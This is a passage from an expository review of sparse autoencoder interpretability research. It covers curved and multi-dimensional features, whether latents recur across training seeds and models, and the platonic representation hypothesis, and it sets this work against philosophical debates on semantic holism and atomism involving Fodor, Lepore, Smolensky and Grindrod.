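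However, a block does not prove that a concept is multi-dimensional. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that one block sometimes merged up to three unrelated straight-line features, and that some curved features split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A rule that made overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) instead uses labelled objects in images to guide what each group learns. The choice of block size, like that of dictionary size, affects which units researchers find.

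### Curved structure from ordinary features

Peng and colleagues, whose theory builds representations from fixed one-dimensional features, reply that such features can produce curves through the way their strengths vary together, without any special multi-dimensional unit.

An invented example with twelve latents, one for each month, shows how overlapping firing can produce a circle. If each latent fires at 1 on its own month and nowhere else, every two months' lists of firing strengths are the same distance apart, 1.41, and there is no circle. If each latent also fires at 0.5 on the months before and after its own, January's list has a 1 for the January latent and 0.5 for the December and February latents. January is then at a distance of 1 from February, 1.58 from March and 1.73 from July. Plotting the lists along the two directions in which they vary most gives a circle in calendar order.

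Peng and colleagues analysed latents from their largest Gemini dictionary. For 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", they kept only the firing strengths of twelve month-related latents. They did the same for 374 colours, written as web colour codes, with eight colour-related latents. In both cases, the firing strengths alone reproduced the curved structure of the full embeddings. The analysis ignored the latents' directions, so similarity between those directions could not have produced the structure.

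The result shows that a curved plot is compatible with one-dimensional features, but not that the network uses them. An SAE that divided a true circle into twelve overlapping stretches would produce much the same firing strengths. The researchers also chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, so the examples show what can happen but not how often it does. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* suggests that discrete features and a continuous manifold can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. The manifold description may be simpler because it replaces many small pieces and their interactions.

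Interventions could distinguish between the explanations in some cases. If setting activations to intermediate points on the colour manifold made a model behave as though it had seen intermediate colours, at early layers as well as near the output, a continuous structure would be the better description. If the behaviour instead changed in steps, as it does for weekdays, that would favour separate features.

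### Dependence on a family and dependence on everything

If the days of the week really are represented as a circle, and Tuesday's position has meaning only in relation to the other six days, this would support local holism, in which a concept depends on a small family of related concepts. Local holism is much like molecularism, which ties "bachelor" to "man" and "married". The circle would not be evidence for global holism, in which a change to the meaning of "church" would also change the meaning of "Tuesday".

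Engels and colleagues' revised superposition hypothesis keeps much of the atomistic picture. It describes an activation as a sum of a few irreducible features, each in its own small space and nearly perpendicular to the others. The basic unit is now a family of directions rather than a single direction, but each family still contributes independently of the rest. The block equation also assumes this independence, so a good reconstruction cannot establish that the families are independent.

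The measured size of the blocks is better evidence for small families. When Fel and colleagues allowed each block in DINOv3 up to 16 directions, the blocks effectively used about three on average. But their measure gives little weight to directions with little variation, so it could miss weak links to many other concepts. On a larger scale, Li and colleagues found that latents that often fire together, such as those for mathematics and code, also tend to point in similar directions. This similarity doesn't show that the concepts depend on each other for meaning.

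The same caution applies within a family. Paris has a position on a map relative to Lyon and Marseille, but "Paris" could refer to the city without reference to that map. Weekdays are a stronger case for dependence because "Tuesday" partly means the day after Monday. Months, years and numbers also have a built-in order, while the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious place in a sequence. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

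## Whether different training runs and different models share features

If a network has atomic features, whether they are single directions or small families of directions, SAEs trained separately on it should find the same ones. SAEs trained on different networks should also have matching latents if those networks learn the same atomic features.

Recurrence is imperfect evidence of whether a feature exists. A search can miss features that exist, and separate searches can find the same feature because they share a bias. For example, training rewards every SAE trained on the coloured shapes for learning a "blue square" latent. The over-split latents in GPT-2 Small also recurred from different starting points, even though they had no clear meaning.

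### How researchers match latents

The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Within one network, researchers usually match latents by using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing whose decoder directions have the highest total cosine similarity. Decoder directions from different networks cannot be compared this way, because each network has its own axes and often its own number of dimensions. Researchers can instead run both networks on the same text and check whether two latents fire on the same tokens. They can also compare how the two sets of latents are arranged as a whole, without matching individual latents.

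| What researchers compare | Works between networks? | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | No | The latents add nearly the same direction |
| Firing on the same text | Yes | The latents have similar triggers in that text |
| Effects of removing a latent | Only if outputs are comparable | The network uses the latents' contributions in similar ways |
| Distances within each set | Yes | The two sets have a similar arrangement |

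The measured overlap also depends on how strict the matching criterion is. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents whose nearest neighbour in another SAE has a similarity above 0.7. The share is smaller when the encoder weights must also match those of the same neighbour.

### Retraining on the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the stricter criterion. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They shared 42 per cent of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30 per cent.

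Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of the Pythia MLP, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The matching algorithm paired it with a latent in another SAE that responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Each run therefore misses some latents that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

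Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions. The 33 most frequently active latents averaged 0.96, and the 127 rarest averaged 0.51. They also had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. Pairs with a direction similarity above about 0.58 scored 8.3 out of 10, while the least similar pairs scored 1.7.

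These results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 0.80 can include a large minority of poor matches, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that made each type of SAE most consistent. Their SAEs were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

The largest study of seeds so far is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring if another SAE had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About half recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and a tenth in at most 5 per cent. The type of SAE made a large difference:

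| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | In nearly all runs | In almost no runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between SAEs with an L1 penalty. Song and colleagues found the reverse, which they attribute partly to the many rarely active latents in their L1 SAEs. The L1 SAEs' stability in GPT-2 does not make their latents better candidates for atoms, because the L1 penalty rewards absorption and composition and so could produce the same mistakes in every run.

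### Why some latents do not recur

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents met the strict matching criterion. With 50 million, the share was 29 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents would stay the same with more data. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of latents recurred in almost no other run.

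SAEs from different training runs can also differ when they have found the right features. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average similarity between the true features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but between dictionaries from different runs it was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature, and different runs learned different sets of latents.

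The unstable latents in GPT-2 suggest another explanation. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were much the same from run to run, although the latents' individual directions differed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because different runs covered the plane with different directions.

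All 20 features in that plane were atoms by design, so unstable latents do not show that a network lacks atoms. But a plane containing one two-dimensional feature, such as the circle of weekdays, could produce the same instability. In that case, the family would be the stable unit, and no set of single directions within it would be the correct one.

The unstable latents also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. They fired less often, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still damaged the predictions less than removing the stable ones did.

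In a control experiment, very few latents recurred across SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable latents therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned, not just on the SAEs being trained on the same text. Automatic descriptions of the control's latents could still score well, so recurrence has to be tested separately even when a latent has a convincing label.

### Forcing dictionaries to agree

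Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to stabilise dictionaries by restricting the directions an SAE can use. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If the activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), the SAE could use (1, 1) or (0.5, 1.5), but not (−1, 1). Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the researchers averaged over 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages.

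On DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for a TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3 and 89.5 per cent).

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes most of this stability to the starting point. The archetypal runs all began with the same decoder directions, so their similarity was already 1 before training, and their similarity at the end is not evidence that independent runs converged. In a test designed to separate the two effects, ordinary TopK SAEs stabilised faster than archetypal ones. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from one seed. They think this probably explains some earlier matches between latents in neighbouring layers.

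Archetypal SAEs had another advantage that does not depend on agreement between runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single latents could identify each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent for the relaxed version and 81 per cent for TopK. Starting from cluster centres may have helped here too, but the test at least compares latents with known objects.

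Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This is a practical way to get a stable dictionary, but its stability is not further evidence for atoms, because the researchers chose the latents that recurred.

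### Whether matching latents have the same effect

Two latents can add the same direction and still fire on different inputs, so replacing one with the other could change what the network does. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, an image model that learned from pictures paired with text. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, recorded the change in the model's output, and then did the same with the latent's match from another run. If the changes are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

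$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first. Li trained five SAEs for each of three setups:

| Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
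|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement is not due to chance. But similar weights did not guarantee that a pair would pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7 failed.

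Li also checked whether the failures were cases of splitting, in which several latents in the second SAE together replace one in the first. A weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents rarely helped, passing for at most 11 of the latents without a close match in any setup. Two dictionaries can therefore cover similar dimensions without being interchangeable in use. However, Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, and the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that more data could have produced more matches.

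A latent that passes the test has a stable effect across dictionaries, but that effect could still vary with context, because the test measures error over all the images together.

### Comparing arrangements across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similarities between models that might hold even if individual latents differed. They first paired each latent in one model with the latent in another model whose activity correlated with it most, which required both models to split text into the same tokens. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and latents that shared a partner. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained.

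They then compared the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in two ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with the distance between every two latents in the same model:

$$D_{ij} = \|d_i - d_j\|$$

The score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. It is high if latents that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other. The second measure, SVCCA, is more lenient because it first rotates and stretches each set of directions to line up with the other as well as possible, and then measures how strongly they correlate.

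For one pair of middle layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. Some groups of related latents also had similar arrangements. In two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But latents for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, which was not clearly better than the 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

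These scores are evidence that the models share structure, but they do not favour atomism over holism, because RSA uses only distances. Two models that arrange the weekdays in the same circle would get a perfect score whether "Tuesday" had a meaning by itself or only through its place between Monday and Wednesday. A holist who thinks meaning consists in such relations would expect a high score, and an atomist could too, if networks store features with similar effects in similar directions.

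RSA can also miss shared atoms. Suppose two models have exactly the same 100 features, and each stores them as perpendicular vectors of length one. Every two features are then 1.41 apart, so there is no pattern of distances to compare. With small random departures from right angles in each model, the RSA score would be about zero, even though every feature had an exact counterpart.

Lan and colleagues' results show that latents can match individually across two models without being arranged similarly. A set of latent pairs could have an average activity correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03, meaning that the latents had fairly similar triggers in both models but little common arrangement.

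### The platonic representation hypothesis

People making claims about convergence between models often cite the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that models' representations converge on its statistical structure as the models improve. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

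Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's width and depth even without real convergence. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from shuffled pairings of items between the two models. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models that handled different kinds of data, such as images and text, still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

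*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when researchers measure similarity by the overlap between nearest neighbours. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that measures of neighbourhoods and of overall structure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

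Even if the original hypothesis were true, it would not imply that models share atoms. These tests compare representations of whole items, such as images or sentences, without dividing them into features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats the existence of a common underlying reality and the sparseness of its representation as separate hypotheses. The surviving result is also about relations. If "apple" has "pear" and "plum" as its neighbours in two models, this fits the local holism that the weekday circle suggested at least as well as it fits atomism. It is harder to reconcile with a strict holism in which every relation affects a concept's meaning, unless the models' concepts differ in meaning despite having the same neighbours.

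### One-to-one matches between models

Evidence for shared atoms would have to come from single latents that match across models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a dictionary on several models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use one list of firing strengths, from which the SAE must reconstruct every model's activations. This helps find concepts that the models have in common, but because the training objective rewards a common code, it does not show that dictionaries trained separately on each model would have found the same latents.

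*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relaxes this requirement by giving each model a private dictionary as well as a shared one. A learned gate assigns latents to one or the other, so features that only one model has can go in its private dictionary. The shared dictionary still comes from a joint search.

Peng and colleagues provide a better test, because they trained separate SAEs on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B before looking for matches. Of the 131,072 latents in each SAE, about 11,000 (8 per cent) had a counterpart in the other whose activity correlated with their own at 0.7 or more. At a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to about 27,000 (21 per cent). Matching latents responded to mechanical bearings, comments in source code, trade tariffs, and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant.

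Peng and colleagues suggest that models may share "platonic atoms". If $z(x)$ lists the strengths of the atoms in a text $x$, two models would represent the text as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f'(x) = A'\,z(x)$$

The directions in $A$ and $A'$ would differ, but each atom would have the same strength in both models. Larger models would learn more of the atoms, which could explain why their representations become more alike.

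The matches favour this idea over the view that models share only an overall arrangement, but the thresholds are loose. A correlation of 0.7 means one latent's activity accounts linearly for about half of the variance in the other's, and a correlation of 0.5 means about a quarter. The latents that did not match are also hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs of the same size shared only 30 per cent of their latents even though both were trained on Llama 3 8B, so some of the mismatch between Gemini and Nemotron may come from the SAEs and not from the models. Comparing activity between two SAEs of the same size trained on one model would show how high the share of matching latents could have been.

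Agreement between models also doesn't establish what a latent represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures cannot solve the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a latent fires on horses and also on cows seen in the dark, it might represent horses and sometimes fire by mistake, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". A latent in a second model with the same firing pattern would correlate with it perfectly under either interpretation. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which is closer to Li's test than to a comparison of activity.

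Even a perfect match between the latents of two dictionaries would not establish semantic atomism, because each latent's meaning could still depend on the other latents in its dictionary, just as bishops match across two chess sets but depend on the other pieces in their set for their role.

Shared text might also explain some of the matches. Peng and colleagues trained both SAEs on embeddings of the same 90 million texts, drawn from datasets used to fine-tune Nemotron. If a collection contains many passages about milkvetch, both SAEs may learn a latent for the plant, whether or not either model represents it as a basic unit. The random GPT-2 control suggests that text alone does not make latents stable, but it compared runs on one network and did not test matches between two trained models.

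A stronger test would be to train each model's SAE on a different collection of texts and compare their latents on a third. If most of the matches remained, the SAEs' shared training texts could not be the main reason for them. The models themselves would still have learned from overlapping human writing, so researchers would also need models trained on separate collections. Latents that still matched, and whose removal had similar effects, would be much better candidates for shared atoms.

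## Philosophical arguments for and against holism about model representations

Philosophers debated whether two minds or networks can share meanings long before SAEs were trained on language models. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that holism makes shared meaning impossible. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so their concepts never stand in the same relations. If every relation contributes to meaning, no two people mean the same thing by a word. According to Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Fodor and Lepore concluded that holism would also make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible.

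Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine two people whose beliefs about Nebraska differ in one respect. One thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. A strict holist must say they have different concepts of Nebraska. The same would apply to two language models trained on slightly different text, or to one model before and after another day of training.

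### Whether similar meanings are enough

Holists often reply that people need only have similar meanings, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity is not enough for a theory of meaning. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead, and if he is lying in a coma on his deathbed, the sentence is still false, even though his state is similar to being dead. They add that similarity does not explain behaviour either, since someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation that looks like one.

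Fodor and Lepore's argument about how words combine is the most relevant to SAEs. If "brown" means the same in "brown dog" and "brown cat", anyone who knows the words can work out the phrases. They take it to be the consensus view that this requires parts whose meanings do not depend on context. Similar meanings are a poor substitute for identical ones, because things are always similar in some respect, and that respect can change. A cat is similar to the leopard in "the leopard is on the mat" because both are felines, and the leopard is similar to the explosion in "the explosion caused a lot of damage" because both are dangerous, but nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar to a cat.

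These are good arguments against using similarity alone to explain truth or the meanings of sentences. They are weaker as arguments about how a network works, because later layers can respond to two slightly different activations in nearly the same way.

### Comparing spaces with different dimensions

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space, where concepts with similar meanings lie close together. In one of his examples, each face has a position on a few scales, and faces that look alike are neighbours. Fodor and Lepore point out that whether neighbouring faces look alike depends on the choice of scales. If one scale measured body weight instead of nose width, distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

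They also ask what gives the scales their meanings. If the concept *apple* gets its meaning partly from its position on a scale of redness, the scale must get its own meaning from somewhere else. Churchland suggested that it comes from causal links with the world. But if a causal link with red things can give the redness scale its meaning, a causal link with dogs could do the same for *dog*, and positions in a space would be unnecessary.

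A space also describes how concepts relate to its dimensions but not how the dimensions relate to one another, so a theory with more basic dimensions leaves out more relations. In the limiting case, every concept has its own dimension, and we learn little more from the theory than that "dog" means dog. A list of 34 million labelled latents comes close to this case if one reads only the labels.

Laakso and Cottrell's answer was to compare two spaces by the distances between their points, rather than by matching their dimensions. Suppose one network represents three colours at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another represents them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 1). In both networks, the distances between the colours are 3, 4 and 5, although one space has two dimensions and the other has three. Researchers later used the same idea to compare SAE latents across language models.

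To test this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways and trained five networks on each encoding. Among networks with the same encoding, the distances between internal representations correlated above 0.87. Correlations also exceeded 0.8 between networks trained on different encodings, for three of the four encodings. They were somewhat lower for the fourth, which replaced each sample's light readings with its number in a list.

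The experiment shows that researchers can compare such spaces, but there were strong reasons to expect these networks to agree. They all learned the same five labels, which pushes reds together and away from blues. Two of the encodings were also almost perfectly correlated before training began. Townsend (2023) extended the method to simple face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces could vary from one network to another. Some of these relations seemed artificial rather than matched to intuitive concepts.

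Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. Showing that two brains are in similar states does not show that the states have similar meanings. They also denied that a concept stays the same when its space gains dimensions. Two people who agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are would not have similar concepts of a rock if one of them also thought that rocks were more alive than turtles.

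The rock example counts against comparing only the dimensions that two spaces share. It counts less against comparing distances, because someone who thought rocks were alive would presumably place them nearer to animals. The objection based on the distinction between neural and semantic spaces is harder to answer. A correlation between two sets of activations is evidence of shared meaning only if distances between activations reflect differences in meaning, an assumption Laakso and Cottrell take from Churchland's theory.

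Distances between points also don't determine what each point represents. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle, moving every label forward by one day would leave all the distances between labels unchanged. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because they know which input produced each point. But their comparison then depends on a link between each point and something outside the space, and atomists think this kind of link gives a representation its meaning.

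Grindrod defends a related reply, developed with J. D. Porter and Nat Hansen. On this view, two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. If "lion" has ten nearest neighbours in each of two models and eight are the same, the models represent "lion" in largely the same way, even if one uses 300 dimensions and the other 3,000. Sharing a meaning is therefore a matter of degree. The finding that words often have similar near neighbours in different models gives this view some support. The reply does not answer Fodor and Lepore's argument that similar meanings cannot explain truth or how words combine.

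### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

A well-known example suggests that networks may not have context-independent parts to combine. Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, takes up a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. To find a network's representation of coffee, start with its representation of a cup with coffee and subtract that of a cup without coffee. The table uses invented vectors based on this example, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

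| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference | Can with coffee | Can without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metal container | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Granules packed in a cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

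In Smolensky's coffee example, subtracting the representation of an empty cup from that of a cup of coffee leaves a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves granules with a burnt smell. The cosine similarity between the two results is only 0.41. Smolensky concludes that there is no single vector for coffee, only a family of vectors that resemble one another. In a network of this kind, context changes the inside of a representation, whereas the context of a word in a sentence is the other words around it. Some features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, belong to the coffee and the cup together rather than to either alone.

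In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) replies that Smolensky's coffee example seems to show context dependence only because Smolensky mislabeled the vectors. Lormand argues that subtracting the cup leaves a list of features, such as hot liquid, brown liquid touching porcelain and burnt smell, rather than "coffee in the context of a cup". Each feature means the same wherever it occurs, so "burnt smell" has the same place in the vectors for the cup and the can. Lormand adds that a family of such vectors would not be enough to represent coffee. The network would also need some way to classify the liquid and the granules as the same stuff, and this might well be a context-independent symbol for coffee.

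Lormand's reply fits the way an SAE describes activations. A dictionary could have a latent for each row of the table, and the latents' directions would stay fixed even though the set of active latents changed from cup to can. But the reply succeeds only if the small features are context-free, and the example assumes this by giving each one a fixed English label. Smolensky used these features for illustration and thought that a real network's features would be harder to name. He also held that when a network fails at its task, one cannot in general blame a single state or part of a state for representing the world wrongly. If so, the small features would also be hard to interpret one at a time.

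The example is a thought experiment, but researchers can test its prediction. If the difference from the cup were added to an empty can, the result would be a can of hot liquid touching porcelain, which is wrong. In the pink elephant arithmetic, by contrast, "pink" taken from a ball worked on an elephant. Colour may be an easy case, though, because a pink ball and a pink elephant are pink in much the same way.

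### Whether changing parts can explain systematic thought

Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn call such patterns systematicity, and in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) they used them to challenge neural networks as models of the mind. They explain the pattern by supposing that both thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. A network that gave each thought its own unit could represent one without the other.

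Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argue that parts like Smolensky's coffee vectors cannot explain systematicity. If "John" stood for something different in each thought, being able to think one of those thoughts would not guarantee being able to think another. Lormand similarly argues that if a part's meaning depends on the whole it belongs to, the part's meaning cannot explain the meaning of the whole.

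Smolensky's answer was a more exact scheme, set out in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). It gives each person and each role a vector, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds up the results. In a small example that leaves out the verb, let Mary be (1, 1), John (1, −1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1):

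| | Lover | Loved one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary loves John | Mary: (1, 1, 1, 1) | John: (1, −1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| John loves Mary | John: (1, 1, −1, −1) | Mary: (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |

We can find the lover in "Mary loves John" by splitting the sum into (2, 0) and (0, 2) and taking the dot product of each half with the lover role (1, 1). This gives 2 and 2, and dividing by 2 gives (1, 1), which is Mary. The same steps applied to "John loves Mary" give (1, −1), which is John. A network that can build one of these sums has the vectors and operations required to build the other, and Mary's vector is the same in both.

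Fodor and McLaughlin were not satisfied because, according to Aydede (1997) in *Language of Thought*, they require a true part to be present whenever the whole is. Mary's vector does not appear in (2, 0, 0, 2), so they argue that it cannot affect what the network does next. Aydede notes that they do not really argue for this last step, and that the philosopher David Chalmers had trained a network that seemed to respond to such hidden structure. In Aydede's view, a network that did this reliably would still have a language of thought, because the theory doesn't specify how a system must store the parts. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still denied that Smolensky had solved the problem.

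An SAE could describe all the sums in this scheme with four latents, one for each person in each role. Each latent would have a fixed direction and an accurate label. But the directions for Mary as lover and Mary as loved one are at right angles, so the dictionary's geometry would not show that both concern Mary. The dictionary would therefore leave out the structure that makes the thoughts systematic.

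### Grindrod's case for holism

Grindrod applies the dispute to current language models, aiming only to work out what picture of meaning they suggest, without claiming that it is true of human language. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) similarly presents holism as a useful perspective on earlier networks, without deciding whether it is correct.

The argument starts with Word2vec, a small network from 2013 that learned a vector for each word by predicting missing words from the words around them. Words with similar meanings ended up with vectors close together. The dimensions of these vectors had no obvious interpretation, and the network had learned only from text, so Grindrod sees no sign that it represented meanings through links between words and things. Instead, it represented how near each word was to the others. Transformers give a word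 a different vector in each context, but Grindrod thinks that nearness plays the same role in them.

SAE features challenge this picture because they suggest that a word's meaning could come from the directions its vector combines. An early hint came from word2vec, where subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as though the space had a direction for gender. SAEs find millions of such directions. Perhaps "king" means what it does because its vector combines *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its nearness to "queen" is only a by-product.

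Grindrod replies that features aren't parts of a vector's meaning just because the vector can be rebuilt from them, which is the point of the analogy with words cut into strips of paper. To count as parts, features would need to look like basic meanings, and Grindrod thinks that mostly they don't. In an example from *Moby-Dick*, chosen because it was unusually clean, four latents fired noticeably on "growing". The one for forms of "grow" fired at 45 per cent of its maximum and the others at 8 to 15 per cent. The "grow" latent nearly covers the word's meaning by itself, leaving little for the others to add.

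Grindrod also lists 25 randomly chosen latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their labels include references to salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries and pilot credentials. Most seem too specific to be the basic parts of other meanings. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents also has far more entries than a language has words, so it does not have to reduce meanings to a small basic set. Absorption and composition add to Grindrod's doubts. A sample of 25 latents from a Matryoshka SAE did not contain much better candidates for basic meanings. Even the most general group in that sample included a latent for errors in a particular method of running computer code.

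### Red without colour

Fodor helped develop the decompositional view but later rejected it, partly because philosophers had found few successful definitions beyond stock examples such as "bachelor", and partly because children do not seem to learn basic meanings first and then combine them. Grindrod thinks a defender of the view could answer both objections. The defender could say that features contribute by degree, which might explain why strict definitions fail, and that training on huge amounts of text provides a new kind of evidence about what the parts are.

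Fodor's residuum problem is harder to answer. Anything red is coloured, so *colour* looks like part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning, the residuum, is whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But it is hard to see what the residuum could mean on its own. If it picks out only red things, it already implies colour, and the *colour* part seems redundant. Grindrod extends the problem to features that vary in strength. If *royal* is part of "king", it is unclear what a word with half as much *royal* would mean.

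Grindrod leaves the problem open, but the mathematics of SAEs suggests a partial answer. A network could represent red by adding two directions, one shared by all colours, so that later layers could treat them alike, and one specific to red. The second direction would never occur without the first, so the residuum of "red" could have a definite trigger, red things, without having an independent meaning. Similarly, a child feature in the theory of Peng and colleagues can have a definite trigger without a definite direction. This account of "red" would help the decompositional view but weaken atomism somewhat, because the second direction would make sense only together with the first.

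A royalty latent that activates at half strength may be less of a puzzle, because its strength could reflect how relevant royalty is to the passage, or the probability the model assigns to someone being royal, rather than how royal the person is.

### From a flat dictionary to a network of neighbours

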